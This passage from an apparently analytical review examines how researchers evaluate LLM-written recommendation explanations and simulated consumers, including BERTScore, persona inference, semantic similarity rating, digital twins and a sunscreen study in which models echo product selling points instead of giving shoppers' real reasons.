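BERTScore was designed to match texts that say the same thing in different words. It represents each word as an embedding that depends on the surrounding text, matches it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. It gives "low price" and "cheap" a high similarity, but it does the same for "expensive" and "cheap" because people use those two words in the same kinds of sentence. An opposite reason can therefore still score well. With common versions of the measure, even unrelated English sentences can score around 80 unless researchers rescale the results, so a score of 84 may mean little more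 than that both texts are short English sentences about shopping.

Wang and Liu give a real example of this in *Beyond Factual Correctness*. A customer wrote that an Italian market was "not fancy, and good for a quick lunch or takeout". A system called LLM2ER recommended it for a relaxed meal or a nicer family dinner, "not just a quick grab-and-go stop". Both texts mention Italian food, families and quick visits, but the explanation plays down what the customer liked about the market.

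Such scores would be easier to interpret if researchers also compared each rationale with the reason a different shopper gave for a similar action. If the score hardly changes, it reflects the topic and writing style rather than the individual's reason. Researchers could also sort the reasons into categories, such as price, quality and habit, and count how often the model's category matches the shopper's. This would treat "cheap" and "low price" as a match and could separate "cheap" from "expensive", though someone has to draw up the categories.

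### Later work on OPeRA

The question remains open for newer models because later studies mostly use OPeRA to predict actions. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), for example, scores its simulated shoppers on exact actions and on how each session ends.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, reran the action test with Claude Opus 4.6. The model exactly predicted 19.09% of 985 actions without a persona, 17.06% with a persona assembled from the users' own interviews, surveys and shopping rationales, and 25.69% with a persona it had inferred from the users' behaviour. The researchers write that both kinds of persona helped, but in their results the persona based on users' accounts of themselves made exact prediction slightly worse.

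To infer a persona, the model lists the alternatives on the page for each action, then proposes beliefs that would explain the user's choice. When a user chose a "Cashmere Vanilla" air freshener in a tasselled ceramic holder, the model inferred that the user values "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony", though the user may simply like vanilla. For each belief, the model has to cite the chosen option and one that the user passed over, which ties the belief to the page but can't confirm the motive. None of the paper's four evaluations compares these beliefs with the reasons that shoppers typed.

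Chen, Lu and colleagues warn that the higher accuracy doesn't show that inferred personas reflect a better understanding of users. The inferred personas describe specific shopping episodes, while the interview-based ones list general traits, and the episode format may suit the task better. The inferred personas could also have contained some of the answers, if they drew on the sessions that the model then had to predict. The researchers held back 30% of each user's sessions when they built personas for a separate test on product categories, but their description of the action test mentions no such split.

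The study also compared inferred attitudes with users' survey responses to statements such as "I usually do a lot of research before making a purchase". On a five-point scale, the predictions were off by 0.94 points on average, which the paper converts to 76.6% accuracy. A model that always answered 3 would score 70% if users' answers were spread evenly over the scale. Predicting personality from a single persona was less accurate than using published population averages. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute this to stereotyping, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Combining seven interpretations of each user reduced the error, but the correlation with users' reported personalities was still only about 0.10.

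Other researchers have filled the gaps in OPeRA with synthetic reasons. *Customer-R1* (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write rationales for actions that lacked one. If it filled every gap in the filtered set, there would be about 27 synthetic reasons to every real one. *See, Think, Act* (2025), which adds screenshots to the simulated shopper's input, trains on model-written rationales and scores the predicted actions. *SimTrace* (2026) generates an entire dataset in OPeRA's format, with a rationale for every action and no real shoppers. Synthetic reasons can be useful for training, as with ShopCART, but matching them shows only that a simulator agrees with another model's guesses.

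### RecPIE's comparison with REASONER

Wang, Li and Chen used REASONER to test whether RecPIE's explanations resemble users' own reasons. RecPIE scored highest of the 15 systems that can write explanations. Two of the measures, BLEURT and coverage, compare the content of the reasons. BLEURT is a model trained to score how similar two texts are in meaning, and coverage is the share of topics in the user's reason that also appear in the explanation.

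| System | BLEURT | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| RecPIE | 0.418 | 0.298 |
| TallRec | 0.393 | 0.280 |
| ExpCTR | 0.391 | 0.281 |
| PETER | 0.387 | 0.282 |
| LLM2ER-EQR | 0.360 | 0.278 |

RecPIE's lead is statistically significant. It is also better evidence than RecPIE's match with Google Maps reviews, because REASONER's users were explaining their own responses to real videos. But RecPIE leads in coverage by less than two percentage points, and it still missed about 70% of the topics. All five systems may pick up the same obvious topics from the video's description. Wang, Li and Chen could have tested this by scoring a list of each video's most common tags, or another user's reasons for the same video.

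They also do not specify whether the test used reasons collected before or after watching. The two sets of tags overlap so little that matching the features that satisfied people afterwards would be evidence about their opinions of the video, not about why they wanted to watch it.

Coverage gives every topic equal weight and doesn't reflect whether the topic counted for or against the item. In the earlier coffee shop example, RecPIE's explanation mentioned three of the four topics in the customer's review, for a coverage of 0.75. It left out that the shop is a good place to work, which the customer mentioned twice and may well have cared about most.

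Wang, Li and Chen's second user-side test, white-box recovery, uses the four Google Maps cases mentioned earlier, in which all five systems named at least one past visit that seemed obviously relevant. In one case, the recommended place was McDonald's, and the customer's last five visits were to a plaza, a park, a cinema, Burger King and Panda Express. Wang, Li and Chen judged by common sense that the two fast-food restaurants were the relevant visits, and RecPIE cited both.

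The test doesn't include the customer's own reason for going to McDonald's. If she went because it was near the cinema, the test would fail a true explanation that cited only the cinema and pass a false one that cited Burger King. It therefore measures plausibility, or agreement with what a sensible outsider would guess. It also can't establish what the recommender used. PETER passed all four cases, although it did barely better than chance in the deletion test. Wang, Li and Chen describe white-box recovery as a basic sanity check, which is fair. Their third user-side test, a survey of which explanations people find most informative, also measures readers' impressions.

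### True facts that don't suit the person

Wang and Liu test whether an explanation fits the user's tastes, and an explanation can fail this test even if it describes the item correctly. For example, a prison drama about hope and redemption might suit someone who likes warm, comforting films, but an explanation based on its realistic depiction of suffering would fail because she has always avoided that in films.

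Their measure, P-EHR, is the average share of features in an explanation that fail to fit the user. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Software extracts the features that the user praised in past reviews, and a language model converts them into embeddings. The average of these embeddings represents the user's tastes.
2. Each feature in the new explanation passes if the user has praised it before, or if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.4 to that average.
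3. The share of features that fail is the explanation's score, so lower is better.

A companion measure, F-EHR, gives the share of features that aren't true of the item. Wang and Liu compared their own system, PURE, with six others, all using Llama 3.1. The table gives some of the results for Yelp, where ROUGE-L measures similarity to the customer's review:

| System | Features untrue of the place | Features that don't fit the user | ROUGE-L |
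|---|---|---|---|
| LLMXRec | 48.9% | 51.2% | 17.2 |
| LLM2ER | 46.3% | 59.1% | 16.8 |
| G-Refer | 18.6% | 55.2% | 16.3 |
| MAPLE | 32.4% | 35.9% | 12.2 |
| PURE | 7.3% | 12.1% | 18.6 |

G-Refer, which retrieves facts before writing, made far fewer factual errors than LLMXRec, yet more than half of the features it cited didn't fit the user. Similarity to customers' reviews was also a poor guide to how well explanations fitted their tastes. MAPLE's explanations were the least similar to the reviews, but they fitted users' tastes better than those of any system except PURE.

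Before writing an explanation, PURE finds chains of facts that link the user's past items to the recommended one, ranks them by how specific they are and how well they match the user's tastes, and gives the best five to the language model. When Wang and Liu restricted it to facts directly about the item, factual errors on Yelp fell slightly, from 7.3% to 6.8%, but the share of features that didn't fit the user rose from 12.1% to 39.5%. So checking facts about the item isn't enough to make an explanation personal. Part of PURE's lead is unsurprising, though, because it selects evidence that resembles the user's history and P-EHR rewards that resemblance.

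To check P-EHR, Wang and Liu had 15 graduate students compare explanations from PURE and G-Refer for 450 recommendations, with three students judging each pair. P-EHR agreed with the majority in 84.2% of cases on Yelp, 80.4% on books and 74.5% on films. The students judged from a summary of the user's past reviews, which the measure also relies on. Their agreement shows that P-EHR captures how well an explanation fits a user's history, but the users never said whether the explanations gave their actual reasons.

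The measure can even penalise a true reason. The sunscreen shopper bought the sunscreen because it was discounted, but her past reviews would probably contain no praise for discounts. "It is 30% off" could therefore fail, and a system designed to lower its P-EHR would learn to leave that reason out.

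## Survey experiments with simulated consumers

Companies often survey consumers about products that don't exist yet, and some now ask language models the same questions. The model receives a description of a person and a product, then writes how likely that person would be to buy the product and why. Most studies of these simulated consumers compare only their ratings with people's. In their sunscreen experiment, Pandey and Jajoo also compared the reasons, and found that predictions of people's ratings were less accurate with the models' reasons than with no reasons.

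### Turning a sentence into a rating

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested simulated consumers for the personal care company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. They used 57 past surveys with 9,300 American respondents in total. Each respondent saw a slide about one product idea and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). For each respondent, the researchers gave a language model the same slide and whatever they knew of the person's age, gender, income, location and ethnicity.

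When they asked for a number directly, the models nearly always chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. So they let the models answer in words and converted the words into a rating, a method they call semantic similarity rating:

1. The model writes a short reply to the question "How likely are you to purchase the product?"
2. A second model turns the reply into an embedding. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating, which range from a purchase being unlikely to its being likely.
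3. The method measures how similar the reply is to each reference statement.
4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

If γᵣ is the reply's similarity to the statement for rating r, the probability of that rating is

p(r) = (γᵣ − γ_min) / Σ (γₖ − γ_min)

where the sum runs over all five ratings. Suppose a simulated shopper writes that she would probably buy a sunscreen because it is easy to apply, and the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.54, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.66. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16. These add up to 0.50, so the probabilities are 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, and her average rating is 3.96.

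The subtraction matters because the embeddings of "very likely" and "very unlikely" are close together, much as those of "cheap" and "expensive" are in BERTScore. Without it, the five probabilities in the example would all be between 17% and 23%. Maier and colleagues also averaged the results over six sets of reference statements because the statements' wording affects the ratings.

The method raised the similarity between the distributions of GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

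### What the 90% figure measures

The study's best-known result is that simulated consumers reach 90% of human test–retest reliability. Maier and colleagues didn't survey anyone twice. They randomly split each survey's respondents in half, calculated the average rating for every product in each half, and correlated the two sets of 57 averages. They then correlated one half's averages with those of an equally large simulated panel. After 2,000 such splits, they divided the average human–simulated correlation by the average human–human one:

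ρ = E[R_human–simulated] / E[R_human–human]

For GPT-4o, ρ was 90%. The plain correlation between simulated and human averages was 0.72.

A simulation can exceed the human–human correlation, which Maier and colleagues treat as the highest it could reach. Both human halves contain sampling noise, so they correlate less with each other than with the true averages. If the two halves correlated at 0.64, a simulation that matched the true averages exactly would correlate at 0.80 with each half, and ρ would be 125%. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the simulation is nine tenths of the way to perfect.

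More importantly, the figure measures accuracy about products, not individual people. Randomly swapping the simulated answers among a survey's respondents would leave every product's average, and therefore ρ, unchanged. The simulation could be wrong about almost every individual and still rank the products well. That may be enough for a company deciding which of 57 ideas to develop.

GPT-4o scored 88% for its ranking, compared with 65% for a conventional model. The conventional model was trained on half of the surveys, using demographics and three facts about each product, and tested on the other half. GPT-4o must therefore have used more of the product description than those three facts. However, Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements may work less well on other surveys.

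Simulated ratings can become more realistic while the ranking of products gets worse. Removing the demographics from the prompt for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made its overall distribution of ratings more like people's, with similarity rising from 0.80 to 0.91. But ρ fell from 92% to 50% with the best set of reference statements, and from 91% to 16% averaged over all six. Maier and colleagues suggest that without a detailed persona, the model rates every product favorably and its ratings depend too little on the product. Each simulated panel also copied the demographics of its own survey, so the demographics could have helped to rank the products if their surveys had different kinds of respondents. Using the same simulated panel for every product would test this.

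None of these figures measures whether the simulated consumers' reasons are true. Maier and colleagues present the replies as rich feedback that explains the ratings. They could compare the replies with what human respondents wrote about their likes and dislikes, but they report only examples. Many people wrote something like "It's good" or repeated the product description, while the simulated replies included a request for more information about side effects and a description of one product as "kinda bougie". The simulated replies are longer and more specific. But the researchers count repetition of the product description as a weakness in the human answers without measuring how often the simulated replies also repeat it.

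### Prices that people would not pay

People can rate a product highly without having to buy it, so pricing researchers often use a method that makes them commit to a price. A participant states the most she would pay, and the researchers draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the product at the drawn price. Overstating her limit could force her to pay more than the product is worth to her, and understating it could prevent her from buying at a price she would accept.

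Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger compared how much people and simulated consumers would pay for four products. Nordqvist (2026) describes their *Journal of Marketing Analytics* study in *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds*. They used OpenAI's GPT models and matched each simulated consumer to a participant's characteristics. On average, the simulated consumers would pay about 86% more than people for a chocolate product, 3% more for a glass bottle, and less for earplugs. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) similarly found that models' valuations were sometimes close to people's but often inaccurate.

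Even for the glass bottle, where the averages were close, the pricing results differed because the individual valuations were spread differently. Suppose half of all shoppers would pay up to $6 for a sunscreen and the other half up to $14, while every simulated shopper would pay up to $10. Both averages are $10. A shop that trusts the simulation will charge $10 and expect everyone to buy. Only half will, so it will take in $5 per shopper, when it could have taken in $7 by charging $14.

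Some of the original prompts included a price range that the human participants had not seen. Removing it changed the simulated valuations substantially but didn't consistently bring them closer to people's. The maximum price a simulated consumer gives can therefore depend partly on a number in the prompt, and an explanation that cites only the quality of the chocolate would omit that influence. The study also used different GPT versions for different products, so it can't show whether models are generally worse at valuing treats than practical goods.

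Wrong valuations affect the reasons simulated consumers give as well as the prices they will pay. If a chocolate bar costs more than most of the people they represent would pay, but less than the simulated consumers would, the simulated consumers will buy it and give reasons for a purchase that most of those people would not make.

### Digital twins of individuals

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding more information about each person improves the simulation. Its "digital twins" are language models that each receive one person's answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. Twins and people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. *Science Advances* published the work in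 September 2026, and Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports 1,784 participants.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy for each answer as

1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

and averaged the results. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. The table combines their figures with those for the simpler versions in InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the published study.

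| What the model, GPT-4.1, received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | – |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | – |

An accuracy of 0.748 is about the same as the 0.75 that always choosing the middle of a scale would score if people's answers were spread evenly over it. The detailed answers added almost nothing to accuracy, but they helped the model tell people apart. On a measure of how little control people felt they had, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full set of answers, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

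These results are compatible with the 90% figure, since a simulation can rank products well without predicting individuals. But Peng and colleagues also found that twins' average answers differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten randomly chosen people. Still, for a conventional model to match the twins' correlations, researchers would have had to run each study on about 180 people first, so the twins save some work when researchers have no data on a question.

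The published version lists five distortions. Twins varied too little from one another, answered like stereotypes of their demographic group, and were more accurate for people with more education and income. They were also more optimistic than people about technology and human behaviour, and more rational. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) applies the same benchmarks and reports better results for simulations built from people's detailed accounts of themselves. These simulations agreed more with the participants than with the base model, so the kind of information may matter as well as the amount.

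Neither comparison tests the reasons that twins give for their answers. A twin with 500 survey answers in its prompt can easily give a reason that sounds personal, such as a preference for saving money that the person reported in an earlier survey. But it might have given the same answer from the person's age and income alone. Masking the cited preference in the prompt would show whether it affected the answer.

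### Simulated customers in conversation

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, mentioned at the start, compared how 31 simulators and 451 people behaved as customers talking to a customer-service agent. Each received a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, pursued it by chatting with the same AI agent, and then rated the conversation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* combines six scores out of 100 into an average. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how people give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rate and the users' ratings of the conversation. For each behaviour, the score is

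2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

where M is how often the simulator does something and H is how often people do it. If people express uncertainty in 20% of messages and a simulator does so in 10%, the score is 67.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0, against 92.7 for separate groups of people compared with one another. Simulators were too cooperative, gave all the details at once, and quietly changed approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would complain. They also rated the conversations too highly, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were above people's by 18% of the scale. Training models specifically to imitate users didn't solve the problem, since the four such models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

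Because the researchers assigned the goals, the experiment can't show whether a simulator can identify why a customer wants something. It matters here mainly because a simulator that tends to agree may raise too few objections to a product. Maier and colleagues' simulated consumers, however, gave lower ratings than people did, averaging 3.77 with GPT-4o against 4.0. Since the size and even the direction of the error vary between tasks, a company can't correct for excessive positivity by subtracting a fixed amount.

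### The sunscreen experiment

Pandey and Jajoo surveyed 94 English-speaking Indian women aged 22 to 40, mostly from cities, who had recently bought sunscreen. Each first answered questions about herself and her sunscreen habits, including how much she trusted claims about sun protection and how much she worried about sunscreen leaving a white film on her skin. She then saw descriptions of three invented products in random order:

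- SunVeda, based on Ayurveda (traditional Indian medicine), with turmeric and other plant ingredients, for 499 rupees
- Dr. Anita, a dermatologist's formula tested on Indian women, for 699 rupees
- Hae, a light Korean sunscreen, for 1,299 rupees

After each description, each woman rated how likely she was to buy the product, how believable it was and how different it seemed from others, and wrote why. At the end, she ranked the products and picked one or none. Dr. Anita won with 39 picks, ahead of SunVeda with 32 and Hae with 19, and four women picked none.

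The 94 women made 282 judgements. Pandey and Jajoo coded the written explanation for each judgement into seven families of reasons. A reason counts as +1 if it favours buying, −1 if it is an objection, and 0 if the woman didn't mention it.

| Family | +1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and value | Worth the price | Too expensive or poor value |
| Proof | Trusts the claims | Doubts the claims |
| Natural ingredients | Natural or traditional methods appeal | They reduce trust |
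| Premium or Korean appeal | Attractive | Excessive or irrelevant |
| Local fit | Suits Indian skin and climate | Does not suit them |
| Feel and routine | Good texture, no white film | Wrong for daily use |
| Safety | Reassured | Worried |

Unlike text-similarity scores, these codes separate "cheap" from "too expensive". GPT-5.4-mini coded every explanation, and the larger GPT-5.5 recoded those that seemed likely to cause mistakes. Both models could see the product description but not the woman's ratings, and both were told not to infer a reason merely because the product had the relevant feature.

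Pandey and Jajoo then trained a regression to predict how likely each woman was to buy each product:

Ŷ = f(D, K, X, Z)

D is what the researchers knew about the respondent, K is her sunscreen habits and attitudes, X is the product, and Z is the list of seven reason codes. The regression gives each input a weight and adds up the results. The researchers always tested it on held-out respondents.

Without reasons, the regression's mean absolute error was 0.863 points on the five-point scale. Adding the women's own reasons reduced the error by 28%, to 0.625. When the regression already included the women's ratings of believability and difference, adding the reasons still lowered the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

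### The models' own reasons

The next step was to keep this regression and replace the women's reasons with reasons from a language model, which had not seen what the women wrote about the product or how they rated it. If the model had worked out each woman's reasons correctly, the predictions would stay about as good. Pandey and Jajoo obtained simulated reasons in three ways:

- Google's Gemma 4 31B answered the survey in words, using a fictional persona of similar age from a similar kind of city and a summary of sunscreen habits among comparable respondents. The researchers then coded its answers.
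- Gemma answered as a sceptic, a moderate and an enthusiast, twice each. This version also had the woman's own comments on the other two products.
- A GPT-5 model received the woman's actual details and chose the codes directly. The researchers tried this on only 30 difficult judgements.

For comparison, they set all the reasons to 0 in one test and shuffled the women's reasons between judgements in another. The table gives the regression's mean absolute error with each set of reasons.

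| Reasons supplied | All 282 judgements | 30 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's own | 0.625 | 1.278 |
| None | 0.918 | 1.760 |
| Shuffled | 1.001 | 1.853 |
| Gemma, ordinary survey answers | 1.140 | – |
| Gemma, three attitudes | 1.013 | – |
| GPT-5 model, codes chosen directly | – | 2.276 |

All three kinds of simulated reasons led to larger errors than setting every reason to 0, which gave an error of 0.918. Even this comparison slightly favors the simulated reasons, because the regression had been trained to rely on reasons that were then missing. A regression trained without reasons had an error of 0.863.

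Pandey and Jajoo predicted ratings with less error when they converted Gemma's three-attitude answers directly into ratings by semantic similarity rating (0.867) than when they extracted reasons and ran those through the regression (1.013). This is direct evidence that a simulated consumer can give a reasonable rating without giving the right reasons. Part of the gap may come from the method, though, because the direct ratings were averaged over six answers, while the reason codes came from a majority vote. Averaging tends to pull predictions towards the middle of the scale and reduce large errors.

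Pandey and Jajoo also found that always picking the best of the three attitudes for each judgement would reduce the error of the direct ratings from 0.867 to 0.485. They take this to mean that the pool contains useful responses but selecting them is difficult. But picking the best guess after seeing the answer guarantees an improvement. If the sceptic always predicted 2, the moderate 3 and the enthusiast 4, one of them would be right for every rating from 2 to 4 and off by one for the rest. With ratings spread evenly over the scale, the average error would be 0.4, even though the predictions used no information about the woman or the sunscreen. When the researchers trained a system to select an attitude without seeing the answer, it did little better than a plain average.

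### Concept echoing

Pandey and Jajoo call the most common failure "concept echoing." The model repeats the selling points in a product description, which marketers call a concept, as the respondent's reasons.

One woman, presumably writing about SunVeda, doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough. Her reasons score −1 for natural ingredients and −1 for proof. SunVeda's description presents its plant ingredients and testing on Indian skin as advantages, so a simulated respondent may instead say that she likes natural products and wants something made for Indian skin. Those reasons score +1 for natural ingredients and +1 for local fit.

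Suppose, for example, that the regression predicts a rating of 3.3 without any reasons and that each reason moves the rating by 0.6. These numbers are invented, and the real regression weights the seven families differently.

| Reasons supplied | Calculation | Predicted rating | Error if she rated it 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 3.3 − 0.6 − 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| None | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| The model's | 3.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

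The model's reasons are worse than none because they move the prediction in the wrong direction. A reader would probably still find them convincing because, like the natural-ingredients caption on the invented shopper's sunscreen, they describe the product correctly and sound like what its buyers say.

One of the study's measures is the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of families, which ignores the direction of each reason. Here the overlap is 1/3, because the woman and the model both mention natural ingredients, out of three families in total, although their reasons point in opposite directions. In the 30 hard cases, the average overlap was 0.203. When the woman and the model mentioned the same family, the directions differed a third of the time.

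The pattern of errors fits concept echoing. Product descriptions contain selling points and no objections, so a model that echoes them should find the favourable reasons and miss the objections. In the hard cases, the GPT-5 model identified 91% of the women's favourable reasons but only 38% of their objections. Gemma identified 56% of the favourable reasons and 23% of the objections in its ordinary answers, and 73% and 44% in its three-attitude answers.

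But a model that was too positive, or that named too many reasons, would produce a similar pattern. Only 21% of the families that the GPT-5 model marked as relevant in the hard cases had appeared in the woman's explanation, even though it was instructed to give at most two reasons for most judgements. A model that names many favourable reasons will include most of the true ones by chance. A more specific test would be to delete the plant ingredients from SunVeda's description and generate the reasons again, with the same information about the respondent. If the new reasons no longer included her liking for natural products, that reason must have come from the description.

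An echoed reason can also be true. Companies choose selling points that they expect to work, and some women did like SunVeda for its plant ingredients. But an echoing model also gives this reason for women whom those ingredients put off, so a company can't use its reasons to learn who will object or what to change.

### Reasons or ratings in other words

The women's reasons may have predicted their ratings so well because the women wrote the reasons after giving the ratings. A woman who has just rated a sunscreen 2 out of 5 knows that her explanation should be critical, and in choice-blindness experiments people readily justify choices they didn't make. Even if she based the rating on a vague impression and then looked for an objection, the objection would help a regression predict the rating.

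Pandey and Jajoo left out anything that plainly restated the rating, such as "I would buy this". But each of the seven codes still has a positive or negative sign, and one can infer a lot from the signs alone about how much the consumer liked the product. As another check, they replaced the codes with a count of the positive and negative points in each explanation, without recording what the points were about.

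| Added to the basic regression | Error | Error with believability and difference ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.717 |
| Seven reason codes | 0.625 | 0.564 |
| Count of positive and negative points | 0.593 | 0.563 |

The count predicted at least as well as the codes, and was slightly better at predicting which product each woman finally picked. So the drop in error from 0.863 to 0.625 doesn't show that it matters whether a woman objected to the price or the texture. Pandey and Jajoo conclude that part of the value comes from the positive or negative tone and part from the reason categories, but this check gives no evidence that the categories contribute. To test that, they would need to add the codes to a regression that already includes the count and see whether the error falls further.

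Shuffling is also inconclusive, because it moves whole sets of reasons from one judgement to another. A woman who hated a product may receive the reasons of one who loved it, which changes the tone as well as the content. A better control would adapt the false-reason test described earlier, keeping each woman's number of favourable and unfavourable reasons and changing only what those reasons are about.

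This weakens the claim about the women's reasons more than the claim about the models' reasons. If a simulated respondent's answer is that a woman likes natural products when she distrusts them, both the tone and the reason are wrong, and either error makes the simulated respondent unreliable.

The experiment also can't establish what drove the women's ratings, because the three sunscreens differ in price, origin, ingredients and evidence. A woman who rejected Hae as too expensive might have rejected it at 499 rupees too. A conjoint experiment could have measured the effect of price separately. Pandey and Jajoo make no causal claim, and describe the reasons as given after the ratings.

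### How far the result extends

The women knew their own reactions to the product, an advantage no simulator could match. Pandey and Jajoo trained conventional models to predict each woman's reasons from her details, her sunscreen habits and the product, but these models had only modest success with most families. The data therefore probably lacked much of the information needed to identify a woman's reasons. The simulators could not be expected to identify reasons without that information, but they could have avoided doing worse than a prediction of no reasons. When the data don't show whether a woman distrusts plant ingredients, for example, a model could leave that code at 0 or give a probability for each possible reason.

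The problem also looks worse in the 30 hard cases than it is overall. The GPT-5 model's reasons raised the error by 0.52 in those cases compared with no reasons, while Gemma's raised it by 0.10 to 0.22 on all 282 judgements. Even with the women's own reasons, the error in the hard cases was 1.278, twice as high as on the full set. Pandey and Jajoo don't describe exactly how they chose these cases, but the explanations they singled out for recoding included women who rejected Hae's price or doubted Ayurveda. If the hard cases resemble those, a selling point had put the women off, and echoing does the most damage in such cases.

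The study included few women and only one kind of product, so its exact numbers are unlikely to hold elsewhere. Within the sample, the evidence that the women's own reasons reduced error is fairly strong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.30 for the reduction. The paper gives no confidence interval for the errors in the 30 hard cases, where a few very bad predictions could affect the average.

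The three sets of simulated reasons differ in the model, the information it received and the form of its answers. Gemma's persona described a fictional woman, so some of its mistakes may come from her background. The GPT-5 model had the real respondent's details but was tested only on the hard cases. Pandey and Jajoo rightly avoid ranking the models on this basis. Running one model through all three procedures on all 282 judgements would show whether direct coding is worse than answering in words. Repeating that with other models would show whether stronger ones echo less.

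## User studies and deployed systems

User studies provide little evidence that false explanations put customers off. Readers tend to prefer longer explanations and ones that mention films they know, whether or not the text describes how the recommender works. Ratings and clicks therefore probably can't replace masking tests as a check on accuracy. Showing explanations may well increase clicks too, which gives platforms a reason to write them that has little to do with accuracy.

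### Explanations that could not be true

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) included some explanations that could be true only by luck. The study's film recommender follows links in a knowledge graph. For example, it might go from a user who watched *Interstellar* to the genre "drama film", and then to *Dark Water*. The path records how the recommender reached the film, so an explanation drawn from it has a factual basis.

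The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, explain each of 989 recommendations under 18 prompts. Some prompts included the path, some the user's viewing history, and some neither. With neither, the model had no information about the user's tastes or the recommender, and it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other models did the same.

Fourteen language models rated all the explanations, and 216 people rated a sample from five of the prompts. Each person saw eight explanations from the same prompt and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements, such as "The explanation convinces me to watch the recommended movie." The recommendations were for other users, so the participants were not judging their own choices.

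| What the prompt contained | People's average | Language models' average |
|---|---|---|
| A lay reader and a goal of transparency, but no facts about the user or recommender | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| A lay reader and the viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People rated the made-up explanations highest and the only ones based on the path lowest. The low ratings may reflect length rather than truth, because the path explanations were usually a single sentence of about 28 words, and both people and models rated longer texts higher. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because their prompts differ only in the viewing history, and including real films from the user's past did not raise the ratings. A stricter test would compare true and false paths in explanations of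 the same length.

Readers also had little chance of spotting invented details. The language models received only three films from each user's history, and three films can't rule out that the user also loves thrillers. Wardatzky and colleagues accept that people might notice more when reading about themselves. A user would know if an explanation cited a film she had never seen, but she still couldn't tell whether the recommender had used a film she had seen.

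People rated six statements about the explanation, none of which was about whether it was true. They agreed most, at 3.78 on average, that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. That confidence is hard to justify because four of the five prompts contained nothing about how the recommender had chosen the film.

The language models' ratings of the recommended films changed with the explanation, even though the films and users stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3.1's average rating of how good the recommendation was and how well it suited the user ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across the prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5's average varied least, from 1.74 to 2.55. A company that uses a language model to compare recommenders could therefore pick one because its explanations are better written.

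### Personal reasons for a best-seller list

In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper, Oshchepkov and Tommasel had language models explain the output of three recommenders. One lists the most popular songs or films, so its recommendations are not personalized. The other two adapt to the user, one by finding people with similar tastes and the other by learning embeddings of users and items.

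One study sampled 50 users of the music service Last.fm and 50 of the film site MovieLens, and explained each recommender's top five items. One explanation came from a fixed template and four came from GPT-4.1-mini under different prompts. The study had no human participants, and the same model rated all the explanations from 1 to 5.

For popular items, the template noted the item's broad appeal. All four prompts for GPT-4.1-mini included the fact that the recommender followed overall trends, and three also included the user's profile and recent activity. The table gives some of the ratings for popular songs.

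| Explanation | Persuasiveness | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.97 | 1.01 | 2.76 |
| Prompt with the user's details | 4.03 | 3.52 | 4.59 |
| The same, in the voice of a music critic | 4.36 | 3.40 | 4.62 |

The template, like the "best seller" caption on the sunscreen, accurately described the basis for the ranking, but it scored almost the minimum for transparency. The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but no information about the recommender, so it could not determine which explanation was transparent. "Accuracy" meant consistency with the user's known preferences. An explanation that links a hit song to someone's love of guitar bands can therefore count as accurate even though a jazz fan would have received the same list.

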